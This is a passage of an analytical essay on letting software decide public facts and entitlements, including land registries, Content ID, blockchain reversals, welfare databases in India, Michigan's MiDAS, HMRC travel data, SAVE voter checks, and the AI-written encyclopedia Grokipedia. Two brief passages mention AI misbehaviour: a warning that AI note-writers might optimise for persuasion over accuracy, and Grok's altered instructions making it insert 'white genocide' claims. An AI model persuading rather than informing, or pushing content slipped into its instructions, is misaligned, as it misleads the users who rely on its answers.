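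Each of those people may have acted on what they found. Under the Danish design, a registration is complete as soon as the program makes the entry, even if the notices to the parties haven't gone out yet. If the program registers the wrong owner, a bank could rely on that entry a minute later, before the right owner has heard about it. A closed case can't be reopened, so any correction requires a new application.

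The legal effect of a register entry varies between countries. Bastholm and Andersen explain that a Danish buyer registers her title to stop the previous owner from selling or mortgaging the property again, and to have outsiders recognise her as the owner. In England and Wales, the register is fully constitutive, because under the Land Registration Act 2002 the entry itself gives the new owner legal title, even if the transfer behind it was a forgery.

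The Act deals with mistakes in two ways. The first is rectification, which means correcting a mistake in a way that harms a registered owner. A court or the registrar can order it, but an owner who is in possession of the property and doesn't consent can lose her title only if she caused or substantially contributed to the mistake by fraud or carelessness, or if it would be unjust for some other reason to leave the register as it is.

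If the claimant Ana Ferreira's home had been mistakenly sold in England, the family who bought it and moved in would start from a strong position. The claimant would have to argue that losing her home because of the nurse's bankruptcy would be unjust, and the Act leaves a person to decide whether she is right.

The second remedy is indemnity, in which the registry compensates anyone who loses because of the mistake. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone at the registry was careless, and it makes no difference whether a clerk or a program made the entry. Claimants whose own fraud contributed to the loss get nothing, and those whose own carelessness contributed may get less or nothing.

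The amount of compensation can depend on which innocent party loses the house. Suppose it was worth £200,000 when the registry made the mistake and £350,000 when somebody discovered it. If a court takes the house from the family, their compensation for the house itself can reach £350,000, its value just before the correction. If the family keeps it, the claimant can get at most £200,000, its value at the time of the mistake, plus interest. That may not be enough to buy a similar house.

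State compensation is probably the best argument for letting software register land without a person checking. It spreads the cost of rare errors across the public, and most owners get faster service in return. But it pays only those who discover the mistake, and money is a poor substitute for some homes. Automation with compensation is therefore well suited to clearing paid-off mortgages from the register, where a mistake leaves an old mortgage listed, and much less suited to decisions that could remove someone as the owner of the house she lives in.

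### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube uses a system called Content ID to find copyrighted material in uploaded videos. A rightsholder, such as a record company, gives YouTube a reference copy of a song. The software turns it into a fingerprint, a compact description of the sound that survives changes such as lower recording quality, and compares each new upload with the fingerprints on file. If part of a video matches, the software makes a claim on the rightsholder's behalf and applies the instruction the rightsholder chose beforehand, which may be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or only track who watches it.

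A fingerprint match is good evidence that the same recording appears in two files. It is much weaker evidence that the claimant owns the recording, because the software relies on the claimant's own statement of ownership. It also can't establish that the uploader needed permission. She may already have a licence, or the law may allow a short extract in a review.

TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* notes that most claims involve no human. Only a few thousand approved rightsholders can use Content ID because it is so powerful. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* breaks down the previous year's claims. About 6.9 million were manual, which leaves around 99.7% automated. Uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims and 1.13% of the manual ones. More than 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

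TorrentFreak's estimate of 22 million disputes treats "fewer than 1%" as a full 1%. The separate rates for automated and manual claims imply about 12 million.

The person who first reviews a dispute works for the other side. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or file a formal request to remove the video. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim expires. If the claimant upholds it, YouTube counts the dispute as resolved in the claimant's favour. The uploader can then appeal, and the claimant must either give up or make the formal removal request. (EU law separately requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise their own decisions on users' complaints.)

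Uploaders typically "won" the 65% of disputes because the claimant backed down or let the time run out, not because a neutral reviewer found for them. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*, writing about the first half of 2021, doubts whether a 30-day wait counts as a result in the uploader's favour, but takes the figures as evidence that claimants don't simply reject every dispute. That seems fair. In the same period, uploaders disputed 3.7 million claims and lost about 40% of those disputes, or roughly 1.5 million. Only 38,864 reached a formal removal request after an appeal. Most of the others presumably ended because one side gave up, which is little evidence of who was right.

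A dispute rate of 0.54% doesn't by itself show that the software is accurate, because some uploaders with a good case may not complain. In 2024 uploaders won 65% of disputes, so about 0.35% of all automated claims were successfully disputed. If half of the uploaders who faced wrong claims disputed them and won, the error rate would be 0.7%. If only one in ten did, it would be 3.5%, or nearly 80 million wrong claims in a year. YouTube's figures are consistent with either rate, and also with a lower one, because some uploaders win when a valid claim expires.

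People may leave a wrong claim undisputed for many reasons. Someone who earns nothing from her videos loses no income when a record company puts advertisements on one. Others may not understand copyright well enough to be sure the claim is wrong, or may worry that a dispute will provoke a formal removal request. A month is too long to wait if the video is about this week's news. Some claims also have heavier consequences than the claimant asked for. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* says the platform blocks any Short (a vertical video of up to three minutes) that is longer than one minute and has an active claim, whatever the claimant's instruction was.

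People mostly make manual claims on material the software missed, so they get the harder cases. Comparing the dispute rates is therefore unfair, so the 1.13% doesn't show that people make worse claims than the software.

### Transfers on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Each coin on it belongs to an address, and whoever holds the secret key to that address can move the coin. The owner signs a transfer with her key, and the network's operators, called validators on many blockchains, check that the signature is correct and that the address holds enough money. If both checks pass, they add the transfer to the ledger. No official approves the transfer, and no registry takes complaints about it.

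An address can also belong to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out under rules in its code. If the code contains a mistake, the network will carry out a transfer that the programmers did not want, because the validators' software accepts every step as valid.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the member's balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the contract had updated the balance. This moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, to an address the attacker controlled.

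For about four weeks, the fund's own rules stopped the attacker from spending the money, so people had time to argue about what to do. On 20 July, most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. This was a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger in two if some operators refuse to adopt it. Some refused and carried on with the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's transfer still stands.

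People intervened again in 2025, on a newer blockchain called Sui. On 22 May an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that about $61 million had already gone to Ethereum when the validators stopped the rest. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, said in a statement quoted in *Sui validators freeze majority of stolen funds in $220M Cetus hack* that many validators were ignoring transactions from the addresses that held the stolen money. The validators did not change the ledger, so the attacker still had $162 million on it but could not transfer it.

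Returning the money took a further step, because only the attacker had the keys. Cetus asked for a vote, in which validators represented the people who had deposited coins with them and the whole network. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), validators with 90.9% of the deposited coins voted yes, and the money was to be held in a wallet that needs several people's signatures until users could have it back. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* describes this as a vote for a hard fork and compares it with the DAO vote, which "fractured the Ethereum community".

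People who oppose such reversals have a serious case. Somebody who accepts a payment and sends the goods needs to know that nobody will later vote to take the payment back. Buyers of registered land get similar protection. Validators who can freeze a thief's money can also freeze a political opponent's, and once they have shown that they can, a government may order them to. If nobody has this power, a government cannot force anyone to use it. Many users chose a blockchain for this reason, and some of them hold that "code is law", meaning that the contract's code is the whole agreement and anyone could have read it beforehand.

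Investors can hardly have agreed to a mistake in the DAO's code that its own programmers didn't notice, so the claim about reading the code is the weakest part of this argument. The ledger reliably records which address controls a coin, but not who is entitled to it. A court can order a thief to return stolen coins, just as it can with a stolen car, if it can find him. A person who loses money to an anonymous attacker usually has nobody to sue, so reversing the transfer may be the only way to get it back.

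The comparison with land also helps the other side. English law protects buyers who relied on the register, but not the forger. In both the DAO and Cetus cases, the recovered money was still at the attacker's addresses, so the reversal did not take it from an innocent buyer. The Sui validators could not recover the $61 million that had reached Ethereum, so Cetus planned to cover it from its reserves and a loan from the foundation. A good rule might allow a reversal only while whoever took the assets still holds them.

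A rule would still need someone to apply it. The Sui validators acted first as police and then as something like a jury, with votes weighted by money deposited. The theft was obvious, so this probably did no harm. But if two traders each say a contract cheated them, a vote by the largest depositors would be a bad way to find out who is right. Validators also won't hold a vote for someone who loses $500.

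### Telangana and Samagra Vedika

Governments also use ownership records to deny people benefits. The Indian state of Telangana runs Samagra Vedika, which combines data from many government databases into a profile of each resident. Officials use it to decide who qualifies for subsidised food and other benefits. As Amnesty International (2024) notes, reporters found that the system had attributed assets such as cars to the wrong people, who then lost their benefits.

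Bismillah Bee is the widow of Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller. The Pulitzer Center, which published the investigation, says the system confused him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. This false match didn't change who owned the car, so the family had the disadvantages of owning a car without gaining one they could sell.

In cases like hers, officials still had to visit applicants, but before deciding they also had to check whether the algorithm had approved the person. They could accept its answer, or reject it if they supplied reasons and evidence. This was formally a human review before the decision took effect, but agreeing took no effort, while disagreeing meant extra work and a written record with the official's name on it. The evidence was also hard to supply when an official had to prove that a poor family didn't own a car.

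The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* says officials accepted that Bee's record was wrong, but then gave another reason to refuse her food. She had been waiting for more than seven years. The report also says the state wrongly denied food to over 15,000 people.

The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* cites a much larger figure from a state affidavit, according to which 1,861,171 ration cards had been cancelled since 2014, most of them as "bogus" or "duplicate". This is not a count of the algorithm's mistakes, because some of the cards may really have been duplicates and the affidavit doesn't attribute all the cancellations to Samagra Vedika.

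The only way to count the mistakes was to check the cards. India's Supreme Court told the authorities to verify all of them in the field and said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious, SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. Unlike an appeal, this remedy didn't require each family to complain, but it came after the families had lost their food. In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

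### Michigan and MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013, and also applied it to older claims, some from as far back as 2007. Until August 2015, MiDAS could find that someone had lied to get unemployment benefits without an employee reviewing the case. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted this, and admitted that it had made matters worse by imposing large fines automatically. The plaintiffs alleged that the state seized wages, income tax refunds and other assets to collect the supposed debts, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

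So all four steps from a score to enforcement merged into one. A tax refund is also unusually easy to take, because the state already holds the money and doesn't have to send anyone to collect it. The owner may first learn of the accusation when the refund doesn't arrive.

The system's error rate was 93% for fraud findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. At the time of that report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and was still checking others. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that MiDAS wrongly accused approximately 40,000 people, while the AI Incident Database gives about 40,000 as the number accused, rightly or wrongly. Applying the 93% rate to all 40,000 would give around 37,000 false accusations, but that assumes the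 cases nobody had yet checked were wrong as often as the rest.

The people affected had a right to challenge the findings, but getting compensation took a lawsuit, which Grant Bauserman and other claimants filed in 2015. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The judge praised it as a settlement of "100 percent" or better for the people whom the lawyers could represent under limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court. Under those limits, only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, although MiDAS had been issuing fraud findings for well over a year by then.

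## Can software settle a public fact?

Government offices record some public facts, such as deaths, residence, citizenship and votes, and their entries determine who gets paid and who may vote. An official or a court can usually order a correction. Encyclopedias, fact-checks and prediction markets only report facts, and a reader who disbelieves them can look elsewhere. Whoever controls the text or the payout has the final say over what they report, and that may be thousands of volunteers or one company.

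### Child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must live in the UK, with some exceptions. Some parents move abroad without telling HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In August 2025, HMRC began stopping payments to people who, according to Home Office travel data, had left the country and not returned.

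The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why the data did not reliably show where people lived. They came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who had cancelled their trip. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and took the ferry home appeared never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy for a short break and came back through Dublin. There are no UK passport checks at the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return, and HMRC stopped her Child Benefit.

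HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that claimants were still working in the UK, and removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC then suspended 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible, so nearly four in ten of the claimants whose payments stopped were probably entitled to the money, even after the payroll check. HMRC nonetheless took the high rate of ineligibility as support for suspending payments before asking questions.

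For the main rollout, HMRC dropped the payroll check at the start. The experienced staff were not available, and HMRC considered the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. The search for absences also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout began.

HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them (about 14,000) as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. HMRC eventually let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so the 59% may include some who had moved away. Under the original process, people who didn't answer the letter lost their benefit, so the 38% may include some who were entitled to it.

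The burden of proof was on the families, who had a month to send return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. A parent who had cancelled her holiday had no return ticket to send. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours) received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, since staff suspended each payment manually and assessed the evidence before a final decision. But when staff ran a simplified payroll check that autumn, HMRC automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the total, based on evidence that had already been in its own systems. This makes it doubtful that anybody had meaningfully considered the cases before suspending the payments.

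HMRC had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible claimants waiting into 2026. It could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstating a payment. By April it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

HMRC resumed in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and gave everyone a month to reply before it stopped any payment. At 2026 rates, the extra month costs only about £117 for one child if the claimant turns out to have emigrated. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, so the travel data were worth having. Most of that saving probably didn't depend on suspending payments before asking claimants about their travel.

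### The living dead of Haryana

The Indian state of Haryana decides who receives welfare using the Parivar Pehchan Patra, a family identity database that links government records about each household. Telangana uses Samagra Vedika in much the same way. The Reporters' Collective found that Haryana had declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, and that thousands of them were alive.

According to the Pulitzer Center, the state stopped paying 102-year-old Dhuli Chand his monthly pension of 2,750 rupees (about $33) because government records listed him as dead. Six months later, in September 2022, he put on wedding clothes and rode a chariot to meet officials, with a band and a placard announcing that he was alive.

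A death entry is normally only evidence that someone has died, and a pensioner who appears in person is better evidence than any database. Yet The Tribune reports that Bala Devi twice gave a local official sworn statements that she was alive and still did not get her pension back. She then went in person to a complaints session, where a more senior official said that her record was now up to date and that the mistake was being investigated. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* describes a widower who was listed as dead after his wife died. An official blamed outdated national identity details in the family database, which explains the error but not why the widower had to find it.

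In an answer to the Haryana Legislative Assembly (2023), the state government said that it stopped 104,655 pensions on the basis of the database between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023, and restored 67,614 of them (65%) after checking again. It attributed the stoppages to information that beneficiaries had supplied themselves. The figures cover pensions stopped for any reason, including widows' and disability pensions, so they don't give an error rate for deaths. Still, the government would do better to check before stopping pensions, given how many it later restored.

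Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that they rely on the algorithm because people lie and hide their wealth. Even if that is a reason to doubt someone's claim to be poor, it doesn't justify doubting that a person who appears before an official is alive.

### SAVE and the American voter rolls

SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) is a US federal system built to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter rolls to search for non-citizens. In a recording obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, an official said the agency had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

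SAVE is most likely to be wrong about naturalised citizens. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security record often still shows their old status. SAVE checks that record first. If it doesn't show citizenship, the system searches DHS databases, but the most reliable ones require an immigration number that voters don't give when they register.

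Texas checked more than 18 million voters with SAVE and in October 2025 sent its counties a list of 2,724 potential non-citizens. Voters who received a notice had 30 days to produce a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager, was waiting for a new passport at the time. AP's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility* (2026) reports that his county temporarily cancelled his registration.

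As with child benefit, the government already held some of the proof. The Texas Department of Public Safety keeps copies of the citizenship documents that people show when they register to vote at its offices. The state did not check these copies before it sent out the list. A spokesperson for the Secretary of State, who oversees Texas elections, said the office is not an investigative agency.

In September 2026 Texas announced that 578 people on the list were citizens and that it had referred 117 cases of possible illegal voting for investigation, according to Votebeat's *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). Passport data for 506 of the 578 reached SAVE only after the state had run its search. Counties were directed to reinstate them almost 11 months after the list went out. In Fort Bend County, nine citizens had been off the roll during the March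 primary, according to La Nación's *Ciudadanía americana y nuevas reglas para votar en Texas* (2026), which cites Telemundo. The La Nación article also reports that Hidalgo County cancelled 148 of its 149 flagged registrations while El Paso County kept all 165 of its flagged registrations, so a citizen's chance of staying on the roll depended heavily on where she lived.

The 578 citizens make up 21% of the people flagged, but only about 0.003% of the voters checked. The two percentages differ so much because, as with the camera vans in Perth, almost nobody checked is a real target. The 21% is a minimum, since about 2,000 people on the list were neither confirmed as citizens nor referred for investigation, and some of them may be citizens who never answered a letter. Of the 84 people on the list in Denton County, 12 proved their citizenship. County workers had registered another 14 by mistake,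 although those people had stated on their forms that they were not citizens. The elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline and fears that some were eligible.

Missouri got much worse results from its first search. The state told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting while it checked whether SAVE was right. In St. Louis County, the list shrank from 691 people to 133 after federal officials supplied better data. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins called it a "good point" when asked whether barring people before verifying the findings was a problem.

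KSL's *Supreme Court restores Trump's mass voter verification system* reports that no overall national error rate is public, and that the departments of Homeland Security (DHS) and Justice did not provide one when asked. The Washington Times (2026) reports an accuracy rate of 98% for 2025, and says DHS has since lowered its target from 99% to 97%. But this rate measures how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, so it can't be compared with the 21%.

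Officials at each level have said the decision belongs to someone else. Brian Broderick, who leads the federal division that runs SAVE, said it was up to states to decide what to do when the system could not confirm citizenship. Texas gave the task to counties, and many counties passed it to voters, who had to prove their citizenship even though the federal government had recorded it when it naturalized them.

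A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026. On 25 September the Supreme Court allowed it to resume while the case continues, as WVIA's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports. Federal law forbids states to remove voters "systematically" within 90 days of a federal election but allows individual inquiries in that period, and the majority reasoned that the judge's order prevented those inquiries too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their registration. With an election weeks away, even a correction within a month could come too late.

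### From a machine count to a certified result

People check the work of vote-counting machines much better. In American elections, the totals on election night are unofficial. Local officials then carry out a canvass, in which they compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, decide which disputed ballots to count, and add valid ballots that arrived late. Many states also audit the machines against the paper ballots. A board or official certifies the result only after these steps, and a losing candidate can still ask for a recount or go to court.

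In 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, a strongly Republican area, reported a large lead for Joe Biden because the county clerk had not updated the settings on all the equipment after a change to the ballot. Officials corrected the totals within days, and a hand count of the paper ballots later confirmed that Donald Trump had won the county.

An audit can detect a wrong winner without recounting every ballot. Suppose 100,000 people vote in an election between Adams and Baker. The machines report 52,000 votes for Adams and 48,000 for Baker, but they have misread 4,000 Baker ballots as votes for Adams, so Baker won by 52,000 to 48,000. Officials draw 150 ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. The machines misread 4% of the ballots, so the sample will contain six misread ballots on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.96^150, or about 0.2%.

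The officials don't know how many ballots the machines misread, but they can work out the smallest number that could have changed the winner. Each Baker ballot misread as an Adams ballot moves the margin by two votes, so to turn a tie into a lead of 4,000, the machines would have to misread at least 2,000 ballots, or 2% of the total. The chance of missing all of them in a sample of 150 is at most 0.98^150, about 5%. If the sample turns up errors, officials draw more ballots, and if the doubt persists they count every ballot by hand. In a race with a reported margin of 0.2 points, the same assurance takes a sample of about 3,000.

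The audit works because the paper ballots are independent of the machines. HMRC's staff had payroll records that they could have used as a similar check. However, the audit checks only how the machines read the ballots, so it doesn't detect ineligible voters.

After Democrats won several statewide races in Texas in November 2026, social media posts claimed that the state had processed 2.9 million new registrations without proof of citizenship, and President Trump asked whether anyone believed the election was honest. KEDT's *Fact-check* (2026) traced the number to a federal survey. The number is accurate for the two years it covers, but it includes people who had moved from another state or county. Texas also removed nearly 1.8 million records in that period, and the total number of registered voters rose by about 952,000. KEDT's explanation has no official force, and anyone who distrusts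 the station can ignore it.

### Wikipedia, Community Notes and Grokipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers write its articles and settle disputes by discussion, citing published sources. No editor has the final say on a fact. The English edition has restricted machine-written text. In August 2025 its editors let administrators skip the usual week of discussion before deleting pages that show clear signs of unreviewed output from a language model, such as references to books that don't exist. That November, they adopted a guideline against using such models to create new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they extended the guideline to generating or rewriting article text, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation that a person checks.

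Community Notes lets users of the social network X write short corrections to posts. Other users rate these notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everyone sees. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write notes too, but only people can rate them.

The algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It models each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

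where *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is how well the note suits that rater's viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

Suppose that four-fifths of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest −1, and that *μ* and *i*ᵤ together come to 0.3. The larger group gives one note full marks (1) and the smaller group gives it 0. Its average is 0.8, but the model attributes most of this to viewpoint: *f*ₙ is 0.5 and *i*ₙ is only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. Another note gets an average of 0.8 from both groups. Its *i*ₙ is 0.5, and X shows it. (The real system adds further adjustments.)

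A majority therefore can't push a note through by numbers alone. The drawback is that most notes never appear. In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that more than 90% had never reached the public. AI can write more notes, but it can't make opposing raters agree on them. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at X, support combining AI writers with human raters, but warn that the AI might learn to write notes that are persuasive rather than accurate, and might overwhelm the raters. Agreement between opponents is also only a sign of accuracy, because both sides can be wrong.

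Grokipedia comes closest to giving a machine final authority over facts. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, which its language model, Grok, had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest a correction, but Grok decides whether to make it.

*What Did Elon Change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. It found that much of Grokipedia was highly derivative, and that the two differed most in articles on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. The study found the same pattern using outside scholars' ratings, so the result doesn't depend only on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors, whom some people consider biased. It is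 also hard to see a good reason for an encyclopedia to rely on Stormfront. However, citation counts don't show how many of Grokipedia's statements are false.

The best large test of accuracy from that period covered AI assistants rather than encyclopedias. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The assistants' developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones, so the percentages are probably out of date.

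### Who decides a bet?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone has to declare whether it happened. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, does this itself, using the rules and sources named in each contract.

The prediction market Polymarket has long relied on a system called UMA to settle many of its markets. A participant proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, which she loses if she is wrong. If nobody objects within a set time, usually two hours, the proposal stands. If disputes continue, holders of UMA's digital token vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward and the others pay a penalty, so each has a reason to vote as she expects the rest to vote, even when that differs from what happened. Voters can also have money on the outcome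 they are deciding.

In 2025 people traded more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The token holders who settled the bets decided that he had not worn one. Both sides had seen the same photographs but disagreed about what counts as a suit.

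Hall (2026), a political scientist, proposes in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* that an exchange should fix a particular language model and its instructions when a market opens. Traders could then test the judge before they bet, and nobody could bribe it afterwards. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, by Bosse and colleagues (2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about future events and looked up the answers months later, with an estimated accuracy of about 95%. This is promising for routine questions but weak evidence about disputed ones, because the agents had written their questions to be unambiguous, and a market most needs a judge when a question's wording doesn't settle the answer.

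### A neutral arbiter with one owner

Hall's proposal contains the best case for letting machines settle questions of fact. A language model has no money on the result, doesn't get tired of an argument, and can apply the same instructions to a politician from either party. UMA's voters do have money on the result, and volunteer editors have political opinions. Since no human institution is neutral either, showing that a model has some bias doesn't show that it is worse than the people it would replace.

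The danger is that whoever writes the software's instructions can bias its answers. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the model's instructions without authorisation. That one edit altered the answers people received all over the world, and most of them had no way to see the change. A biased Wikipedia editor, by contrast, has to argue with other editors, leaves a record of her changes in the page history, and can influence only the articles she has time to edit.

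Fixing the model in advance, as Hall suggests, would prevent a late change of this kind, but it would not remove a bias the model already had. A fixed model is also easier to game, because a trader with a large bet could practise on it and plant articles likely to sway its ruling. Traders who dislike the judge can stay out of the market, but a voter or a pensioner cannot opt out of the office that keeps her record, so the case for a machine as sole arbiter is much weaker for such records, even if the machine is just as neutral.

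## Would a human decision still matter if machines were just as accurate?

Suppose a benefits agency replaced its caseworkers with software that made as many mistakes as they did, and no worse ones. Many people would still object, but they would need a reason other than accuracy, and legislators may need one too. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) calls it a puzzle that European and American lawmakers insist most firmly on a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and public administration.

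Two very different questions help test the reasons people give. One is whether two fingerprints came from the same finger. It has a single true answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's hardship or good character. The other is who should get Edith Hale's house, in an invented case. Edith signed a will leaving it to her daughter Ruth, who lives abroad. Her son Daniel gave up his job to nurse her for eight years, and he says she promised it to him. A judge must find out what Edith said and decide how much a spoken promise should count against a signed will.

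### Dignity

People who object on grounds of dignity say that nobody should be handled as a data point. They often draw on Immanuel Kant's rule that we must always treat a person as an end and never merely as a means. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it struck down part of a law that let the state shoot down some hijacked planes, objecting that the state would be treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. An agency that merges two women's records does far less harm, but the complaint is similar, because the agency has dealt with the women as entries in a list and nobody there has thought about either of them.

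Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest criticism in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He doubts that people always feel more respected in front of another person. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. Huq mentions Woebot, a chatbot therapist whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that claimants might find a similar program less humiliating than a welfare office. He also thinks "dignity" is too vague to settle the matter; a 2011 survey found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five senses.

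Bala Devi's case in Haryana supports him. She lost her pension because she was listed as dead, and the human official she dealt with twice still didn't restore it. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that we may at least accuse the official of disrespect, because he was capable of respect and a program isn't. That seems right, but it would hardly have comforted her. Involving a human protects dignity only if that person listens and has to justify what they do.

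### Being heard

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled for John Kelly and other New Yorkers after the city stopped Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. Columbia University's *contestability and law*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the Court's view that due process requires above all an opportunity to be heard. A hearing can expose a mistake, but some legal theorists value it even when nothing the person says will change the result. T.R.S. Allan argues that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on treating her as a morally responsible equal who can take part. Similarly, the humanitarian project behind *AllotNet* holds that the final decision should stay with a human being whom one can ask "why?".

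Huq finds little protection for this interest in existing law. An American defendant has a right to choose her lawyer, but the lawyer then speaks for her, so Huq thinks the law protects her choice of representative more than her personal involvement. A criminal trial may be as baffling as an algorithm to someone without legal training, and the best explanation of an algorithm's output might even come from another program. He suspects that what remains is "little more than an aesthetic preference" for dealing with a person, which our children may not share.

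People now seem to prefer human decisions. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, notes research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) predicts that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions instead. Huq isn't persuaded by Allan's view that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations, but he admits that his legal examples can't refute it, because that would take a full theory of what makes a state legitimate.

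Explaining a decision is also different from listening to someone's objections. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story was told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check using data from the web had wrongly flagged her. A program could have shown her which facts counted against her, but she needed someone to listen when she said they were wrong and then look into it, as one conscientious person eventually did.

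Still, a program could in principle do this too. Language models can already hold a conversation, ask for a document and revise a conclusion. If one did so as accurately as a caseworker, Taylor would have had her hearing, but no one would have been accountable for the decision. The argument from participation therefore depends heavily on accountability.

### Accountability

When a person decides, there is someone to blame, sue or vote out. Nobody can discipline a program or make it regret what it did. Alain Vizcay Osorio, for example, could sue Detective Kilmer by name over the arrest in Kentucky, and a judge could ask what Kilmer had told the court.

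One objection is that people can hold an institution responsible even if no human decides each case. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million over fraud findings that no employee had reviewed. The English land registry compensates people for its mistakes whether a clerk or a program made them. Voters can also remove the politician who bought the software.

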